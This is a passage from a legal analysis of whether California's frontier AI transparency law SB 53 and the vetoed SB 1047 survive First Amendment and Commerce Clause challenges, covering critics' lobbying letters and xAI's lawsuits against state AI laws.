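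SB 53 differs from all of these because California does not supply the warning. A developer writes its own summary and may conclude that the danger is tiny. The reporting requirement in *NetChoice* failed despite similar freedom, but under SB 53 no developer has to repeat the state's view of a scientific dispute.

#### Facts and forecasts

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. Most of SB 53 follows this advice. The basic transparency report is purely factual, and nobody is likely to object on principle to stating a release date.

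The risk summaries are also constitutionally safer than the forecasts in SB 1047's statement of compliance. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the assessments it made under its own framework. If those are laboratory tests, it can report only the share of the biologists' questions that the model answered correctly. If the framework calls for an estimate of how many people might die, the developer must summarize that too, but only because it chose to make the estimate.

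The July version would also have required developers to explain why their evidence supported their conclusions, give their reasons for each decision to release a model, and describe the limitations of their assessments. These explanations would have been much closer to the opinions that the *NetChoice* court said California probably could not demand. Dropping these requirements did more than any other change the legislature made to answer the compelled-speech objection.

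SB 53 still requires two smaller explanations, one for a company's redactions and one for any material change to its framework. Explaining a change could embarrass a company that weakens a promise, but a court has applied the lenient *Zauderer* test even to a federal rule requiring companies to explain why they buy back their own shares. xAI complained that California's training-data law, AB 2013, destroys trade secrets by requiring disclosure. SB 53 answers much of that complaint by allowing redactions.

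The summaries of internal risks are harder to defend as commercial speech because they concern models that customers may never be able to buy, and only the state reads them. The privacy committee valued them because the most serious risks may appear well before a release. That is a good reason to want the information, but it does not connect the information to a sale. California would have to rely instead on the long history of companies reporting hazards to regulators.

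#### Which test would a court use?

Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013 in March 2026, reasoning that its summaries help people compare AI models. The ruling was only a partial victory for California, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain. Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because the case was so far from the misleading advertising that test was designed for. Under intermediate scrutiny, he thought it too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

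*XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), a brief filed in the appeal in July, urges the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer* and to count more than offers of a sale as commercial speech. If the court agrees, SB 53's requirement to publish reports will be much easier to defend. But some judges think *Zauderer* covers only laws against deception.

One of Bernal's points about AB 2013 would not help SB 53. Citing a legislative analysis, xAI had argued that AB 2013 was really an attempt to root out bias. Bernal replied that the quoted passage came from a supporter's testimony, not from the law. A challenger to SB 53 could quote the statute itself, in which the legislature says it wants to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms." SB 53 requires some disclosures that explain how a product works and some that make it look harmful, and Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more wary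 of the second kind.

Under strict scrutiny, a challenger could repeat the *Sanchez* panel's point that California might encourage voluntary disclosure instead of requiring it. The legislature prepared a good answer when it declared that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting is not consistent or sufficient. The governor's working group on frontier models gave another reason to require disclosure, noting that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and that AI companies know more about their own models than anyone else does.

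SB 53 is weaker on the evidence of danger. The July draft said there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the enacted law says only that "there is concern." A court would look at the actual evidence and not just this wording, but it was an odd concession in a law that the state might have to defend with proof of real harm.

The working group also gave challengers an argument that SB 53 covers too few companies. It cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A challenger could ask why California, if it is worried about mass casualties, requires risk summaries only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The state would answer that it can start with the companies best able to pay for compliance.

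SB 53's frameworks and published risk summaries would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The summaries would be at serious risk of being struck down under strict scrutiny, though less so than SB 1047's forecasts would have been.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. SB 1047 had no comparable general rule. SB 53's ban is not limited to the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a newspaper article, a podcast or testimony before the legislature.

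SB 53 makes an exception for statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive who has not read her company's test results writes in a newspaper that AI could never help anyone make a biological weapon. She may believe it, but if the tests found otherwise, the Attorney General could argue that it was unreasonable for her not to check. SB 1047's much-criticized perjury provision generally protected executives who believed what they swore to. The penalty under SB 53 is a fine for the company rather than prison for the executive, but it applies to careless statements as well as lies.

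The First Amendment protects some false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honors. SB 53's restriction on false statements also applies only to developers, so a critic who exaggerates a model's danger risks no fine. A company could argue that California penalizes only one side of a political debate.

States can punish misleading commercial speech, though, and California courts define commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public defense of working conditions in its suppliers' factories was commercial speech, even though some of it appeared in letters to newspapers and universities. On that view, a developer's reassurances about its own model would usually count as commercial speech. But federal courts do not have to follow *Kasky*, and an executive's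 opinion about AI policy is less closely tied to selling a product than a claim about how shoes are made.

The clearest constitutional problem that SB 53 created is that its ban on false statements applies to opinions about the chance of a catastrophe. The state could easily defend the ban in a case against a company that advertised a safety test it never ran. The July draft was worse because it had no exception. CalChamber's coalition wanted the ban to cover only intentional, or at least reckless, falsehoods. That would have helped the state in court, but the legislature chose a weaker protection, an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

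### Developers in other states

SB 53 is not limited to developers that do business in California, train a model there or offer one to Californians. Its definition of catastrophic risk also does not require a threat to anyone in the state. SB 1047 at least defined critical infrastructure to include only systems that mattered to California.

The legislature had already written such a limit into AB 2013, which applies to AI systems "publicly available to Californians for use," as quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, covered only models with some connection to New York. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe that act's requirements as similar to SB 53's, so New York could impose similar safety requirements with less constitutional risk.

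The lack of a link to California matters most for the third hypothetical developer, which trains a model in Texas and uses it only in its own offices there. If the developer has enough revenue, SB 53 on its face requires it to publish a framework, follow that framework in Texas, and send regular summaries to an office in California. As with SB 1047, a court would be unlikely to let California impose these requirements on a company that has no other business in the state.

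For companies that do serve Californians, the Commerce Clause objection is now much weaker because SB 53 requires much less of them. SB 1047 would have required a company that trains in Texas and sells in California to build a shutdown mechanism and meet California's standard of reasonable care before it started training. SB 53 instead requires it to post documents online, report serious incidents and keep promises that it can rewrite. A company that gives its weights away, which had the best *Pike* claim against SB 1047, can still do so under SB 53. To win under *Pike*, a company would have to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its benefits to California, which would be hard when the largest developers already publish similar documents.

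SB 53 also does more than SB 1047 to avoid conflict with federal law. Like SB 1047, it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or it conflicts with a federal contract. But it also lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services decides that the federal standard is at least as strict. SB 53 overrides new local rules on catastrophic AI risk, so companies do not have to comply with separate new rules in individual cities. It does not resolve conflicts with other states' rules. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told lawmakers that it would have preferred federal action to "a patchwork of state regulations."

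### Did lawmakers redesign the bill for constitutional reasons?

In 2025, lawmakers gave mostly policy reasons for SB 53. Wiener's office said in a press release that the bill would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. In April, the bill only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition. Wiener added the transparency rules after the working group published its final report in June.

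That report did not endorse any particular bill, according to the groups that sponsored SB 53. The passages the privacy committee relied on recommend openness, incident reporting and whistleblower protection because these would produce better evidence about AI risk. They do not present disclosure as a way around the First Amendment. The committee's September analysis does not discuss free speech or interstate commerce either. It lists more than a dozen ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill and attributes them to "opposition concerns."

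In September, CalChamber's coalition raised practical objections to SB 53. It opposed a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, asked for 60 days to correct violations, and said developers should not have to answer for models that others had substantially modified. It also called terms in the whistleblower rules "inherently subjective." Chamber of Progress had come closer to a constitutional argument in July, when it complained of "forced transparency," but its concern was companies' secrets and competitive position. In the letters the committee printed, neither group claimed that the reports were compelled speech or that California was regulating other states.

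Lawmakers were aware of First Amendment concerns that summer. On July 15, the day before the privacy committee considered SB 53, Senator Steve Padilla told another Assembly committee that he had tried to tailor his chatbot bill "very narrowly" because of free speech concerns. Daily Journal reported that the analysis prepared for his hearing assessed possible legal challenges in light of *X Corp.* It also noted that TechNet and similar groups had often beaten California in court. TechNet was among the groups seeking changes to SB 53, and the changes it won by September, such as less detailed disclosures, also made the law easier to defend in court.

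## Were the objections legal claims or lobbying arguments?

Most of SB 1047's opponents did not argue that it was unconstitutional. In their 2024 letters to legislators and the governor, they mostly wrote that it would drive startups away, hurt open-source software and duplicate federal work. Only a few critics called it unconstitutional, and they relied on different parts of the Constitution. The trade groups that bargained over SB 53 in 2025 did not argue that SB 53 was unconstitutional either.

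### Who made constitutional claims?

The most surprising omission is in a joint letter asking Newsom for a veto, which does not mention any part of the Constitution or NetChoice's recent win against California in the Ninth Circuit. That ruling, on the state's children's safety reports, was the best precedent anyone had against SB 1047's risk assessments. NetChoice (2024) signed the letter with Chamber of Progress, TechFreedom, the R Street Institute and four other groups. The copy on R Street's website, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (R Street Institute, 2024), is dated August 27, eleven days after the ruling.

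The groups argued instead that the state should punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate how companies build it, and that the harms described in the bill were "entirely theoretical." Their most technical complaint was about the $100 million threshold, which depended on average market prices for cloud computing. Cloud companies negotiate discounts with individual customers, so the groups doubted that anyone could calculate an average. A lawyer could have turned this into a vagueness claim, but a weak one, because the bill required only a reasonable estimate from developers. The groups presented the pricing problem as a reason to expect less investment.

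The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had also been suing California on First Amendment grounds since January, over the climate disclosure laws at issue in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. But in its August 22 letter on SB 1047, it argued only that the bill was premature, duplicated federal efforts and might create a patchwork of regulations.

Other critics made no constitutional claim either:

- The software association SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association wanted federal agencies to take the lead.
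- The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), warned about criminal liability and lost tax revenue.
- Analysts from several think tanks, including the International Center for Law & Economics, objected to the cost of compliance and the effect on open-source developers.
- Mozilla (2024), writing with the AI organizations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked for a fuller definition of "reasonable assurance."

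The two witnesses who testified against the bill on June 18 did not raise the Constitution, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) came closer to making a legal claim. In a September 6 veto request written for itself and 13 other organizations, it complained that the bill "Suffers from Vagueness, and Overbreadth." Both words name constitutional doctrines, but the coalition used them in their everyday sense to repeat its complaints about critical harms, reasonable care and model size. It cited no case or constitutional provision.

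EFF had sponsored the lawsuit that led to *Bernstein*, the 1999 opinion that treated source code as speech, but it did not make a free speech argument in its March 26 letter on SB 1047. The letter took a position of "support if amended" (EFF, 2024). It criticized undefined terms, criminal penalties for wrong predictions, and the records that cloud companies would have to keep on their customers. It also warned of "troublesome government control" over models that people might use for legal purposes, which is close to a free speech concern. EFF wanted the legislature to focus on CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster, and its representative repeated the group's position at the June hearing.

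Neither the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) nor FIRE appears to have taken a public position on SB 1047. FIRE does make constitutional arguments to governors. In October 2025, FIRE (2025) asked Newsom to veto SB 771, a bill on social media companies' liability for what their users post, arguing that the bill "unconstitutionally chills protected speech."

| Critic or commentator | Position on SB 1047 in 2024 | Constitutional claim |
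|---|---|---|
| a16z | Opposed | Interstate commerce, limits on a state's territory, vagueness; no separate First Amendment claim |
| Y Combinator | Opposed | None in the passages that Wiener answered |
| NVCA | Opposed | None |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Prior restraint on code, made separately from the joint letter |
| NetChoice, TechFreedom, R Street and allies | Opposed | None in the joint letter |
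| California Chamber of Commerce coalition | Opposed | "Vagueness, and Overbreadth," citing no law |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | None |
| SIIA and Consumer Technology Association | Opposed | None |
| International Center for Law & Economics and other think tanks | Opposed | None |
| Will Rinehart (AEI) | Critical | First Amendment |
| Gibson Dunn | Advising clients | Compelled speech |
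| Eric Goldman | Critical of risk assessments in general | First Amendment, but not about SB 1047 specifically |
| Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein | Divided | Rejected the claims about weights and chatbot answers |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Wanted changes | None |
| EFF | Support if amended | None |
| ACLU and FIRE | None found | None found |

A group that left the Constitution out of a letter may still have thought it had a constitutional claim. It might have been saving its legal arguments for court, or have guessed that Newsom would care more about jobs. Critics' actions are better evidence of whether their objections were legal claims, because someone preparing a legal claim would normally cite controlling law, read the current text, drop complaints that amendments had resolved, and eventually sue.

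### Did the critics cite the right law?

Gibson Dunn's objections had the best legal support, because they relied on two new Ninth Circuit rulings. Chamber of Progress cited Supreme Court decisions that did not address whether code is speech, and Rinehart relied on *Bernstein*, an opinion the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn. On interstate commerce, a16z cited the right cases, *Pike* and *Ross*, but did not mention that the challengers in *Ross* lost.

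a16z also missed a chance to make a speech argument. It cited *Reno* and a Ninth Circuit decision, *Doe v. Harris*, in a footnote, but only to support its point that unclear laws discourage people from acting. In *Doe* (2014), the court blocked a California law that made registered sex offenders report their internet accounts to the police, partly because they could not tell which accounts they had to report. That precedent was binding in California and concerned a duty to give the state information. The firm could have compared it with SB 1047's reporting duties, but it never argued that the bill violated the First Amendment.

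### Did their claims fit the current text?

Several critics described outdated versions of the bill. On August 6, NVCA objected that developers had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model might "come close" to having a hazardous capability, wording the legislature had removed in June. A month later, the California Chamber of Commerce repeated its outdated claim about customers who want to "deploy" a covered model.

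The think tanks had better timing, because they attacked the "limited duty exemption" while it was still in the bill. ALEC Action (2024), whose chief executive signed their letter, dates it to June 14, and Wiener agreed to remove the exemption four days later. But the think tanks also claimed that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, which the bill never required.

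Members of Congress made mistakes too. In a letter to Newsom, Lofgren and several colleagues wrote that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from NIST, but by then developers only had to consider that guidance. Lovely quotes the letter in *Lies and deception*, an attack on a16z's campaign. The piece reports that a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, and accuses the firm of lying when it said developers would have to "prove" that nobody could possibly use their models for harm. The firm's statement was false, whatever its motive. But Lovely also repeats, without questioning it, Wiener's statement that the bill had never required developers to shut down copies outside their control, although the April text arguably did require this.

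The letter that a16z sent in August was more careful than its public campaign. The firm pointed out three drafting problems:

- The shutdown rule still covered every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it.
- The threshold for fine-tuning had no minimum cost.
- Competitors might use the state's public records law to get confidential safety reports.

The August amendments at least partly addressed each of these complaints, none of which was a constitutional objection. The legislature may have had other reasons for the changes, but the complaints were specific and a legislator could act on them.

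The bill's author also misdescribed SB 1047 in a July 1 letter to Y Combinator and a16z. Wiener (2024) said the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs," but until August the bill allowed a civil penalty for any violation.

### Could a developer escape the bill by leaving California?

The dispute over developers in other states began as an argument about companies leaving California. Y Combinator wrote that companies outside the state would be "free from this burden," giving AI businesses a "massive incentive" to move.

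Wiener replied on July 1 that the location of a company's headquarters did not matter because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. A lab could avoid it, he wrote, only by giving up business in the world's fifth largest economy. He also did not think San Francisco had much to fear from its rivals, writing that "Miami and Austin are not a thing."

He added that California's data privacy laws worked the same way. This comparison weakened his argument, because the state's main consumer privacy law expressly covers companies that do business in California, and SB 1047 did not contain those words.

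On August 2, a16z replied with two conflicting claims: that the bill had no link to California, and that developers could avoid it by moving.

The firm's footnotes suggest a way to reconcile these statements. The firm cited a California case, *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation*, for the presumption that state laws do not apply outside the state. The court held that a state labor law did not cover a nonresident's work in other states, even though the employee sometimes worked in California. A judge might similarly have limited SB 1047 to work done in California, despite its broad wording.

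If judges had limited the bill to California, a16z's logic would have held, because a developer could have avoided the bill by moving to Austin. But California would not have been regulating Texas, so a16z would have lost its constitutional claim. If judges had applied the text literally, the constitutional problem would have been serious, but the developer would have gained nothing by moving.

Each statement supported a different part of the lobbying campaign. The statement about the lack of a link to California supported the warning that the bill invited "obvious constitutional challenges that would mire it in litigation," which gave a cautious legislator a reason to vote no even if California was likely to win. The claim that companies could escape supported a long passage on the damage to California's economy, which mentioned that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas.

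Another of a16z's examples supports Wiener's argument. The firm noted that Apple and Meta were holding back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Both companies were already based in California, so they were avoiding European law by staying out of the market with those products, not by moving their headquarters. Wiener said a developer would have to escape SB 1047 the same way.

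Wiener had invited both firms to suggest clearer language, but a16z suggested none in its reply. Adding "doing business in California" would have removed much of the constitutional objection, but it would also have undermined the warning that companies would leave, so a firm that wanted to defeat the bill had little reason to propose it.

The objection to the bill's reach was a16z's strongest constitutional argument, even though it contradicted another part of the firm's letter. An argument can be both strategic and sound, and a judge deciding whether California could regulate a laboratory in Texas would not have considered who first raised it.

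### Did opponents respond to the amendments?

Some opponents had objections that no amendment could have met. The California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom in September that "there was no fixing this bill." Its lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, had said in June that the committee's amendments were the most substantial so far but did "very little" to address the group's fundamental concerns.

NetChoice and its allies had read the August text and accepted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but they still opposed it because it regulated the development of models rather than their misuse. That is a coherent policy view, but a group that holds it will oppose a clear, constitutional safety law as firmly as a vague one.

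Critics got some of the changes they wanted. EFF had complained that the bill did not define "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior" in its description of a safety incident, and neither phrase is in the final text. The final text also omits the perjury penalty that worried EFF. It keeps the category of harms of "comparable severity," although EFF had asked who would decide what was comparable and by what measure. Mozilla asked for a better definition of "reasonable assurance" on August 8, and a week later the legislature replaced the phrase with "reasonable care."

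Five trade groups that had opposed SB 1047 took different positions on SB 53 the next year. By September 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed to SB 53 unless amended. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The first three groups' softer position suggests that the content of the law mattered to them, not only the fact that California was regulating AI developers.

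### Did anyone take these claims to court?

Nobody could sue over SB 1047 after the veto, so the best evidence comes from lawsuits over other AI laws. No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 in the 11 months since it took effect. Musk's company xAI was willing to go to court, and sued over three other state AI laws between December 2025 and July 2026. Developers may find SB 53 cheap to follow, or they may be waiting for the Ninth Circuit to decide xAI's compelled speech claim against AB 2013, California's training-data law. The state says that law serves "an important governmental interest," according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That phrase echoes the test for intermediate scrutiny.

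#### xAI's suit against Colorado

The case that most resembles a constitutional challenge to SB 1047 began on April 9, 2026, when xAI sued to block Colorado's SB 24-205. That law required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims, based on the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. Vagueness claims rest on due process, so the suit draws on every part of the Constitution that critics had used against SB 1047.

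The speech claim, however, differs in substance. In its complaint, xAI (2026) accused Colorado of trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" on controversial topics. It would be hard to make that accusation against a rule about biological weapons or attacks on power grids, where a developer would object to the burden rather than the state's opinions.

The Commerce Clause claim would apply more easily to SB 1047. NetChoice, which supports the challenge, says Colorado's law covers developers with no presence in the state if their systems affect "a single Colorado resident." SB 1047, read literally, applied even if no Californian was affected. NetChoice also argues that every stage of AI development involves editorial judgments that the First Amendment protects. It could have made both arguments against SB 1047 in August 2024, but its joint letter contained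 neither.

The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Federal civil rights law gives it the right to join equal protection cases that the Attorney General certifies as important to the public. The Justice Department (2026) alleges that Colorado made companies prevent unintended racial and sex disparities while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. Its announcement did not mention free speech or interstate commerce, and SB 1047 contained nothing that an equal protection claim like this one could have challenged.

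Three days later, a magistrate judge put the case on hold. Colorado may not enforce the law, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until the state has adopted final rules. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the law by July. The docket, last updated on November 16, showed no injunction request and no ruling on any of xAI's claims.

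#### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Trump administration has also taken up the interstate commerce argument. An executive order of December 11, 2025 called for a task force to challenge state AI laws and, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, singled out Colorado's law. The Attorney General set up the task force on January 9, 2026, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. The memo's first listed ground is that such laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce," and its second is preemption by existing federal regulations.

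The memo gives official support to the argument a16z made in 2024 but does not strengthen it legally. It contains no legal analysis and does not name SB 53 or any other state law. The Commerce Department was due to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force by March 11, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. When the Justice Department entered the Colorado case in April, it relied on equal protection rather than the Commerce Clause, which xAI had already raised.

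#### xAI's suit against Minnesota

xAI's third target was Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification," which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. This suit rests entirely on the First Amendment. xAI argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad in the constitutional sense that the California Chamber of Commerce did not have in mind. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

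On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after it passed to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI appealed the same day. The appeals court could uphold the refusal because of the delay alone, without deciding whether the First Amendment protects what an AI model produces.
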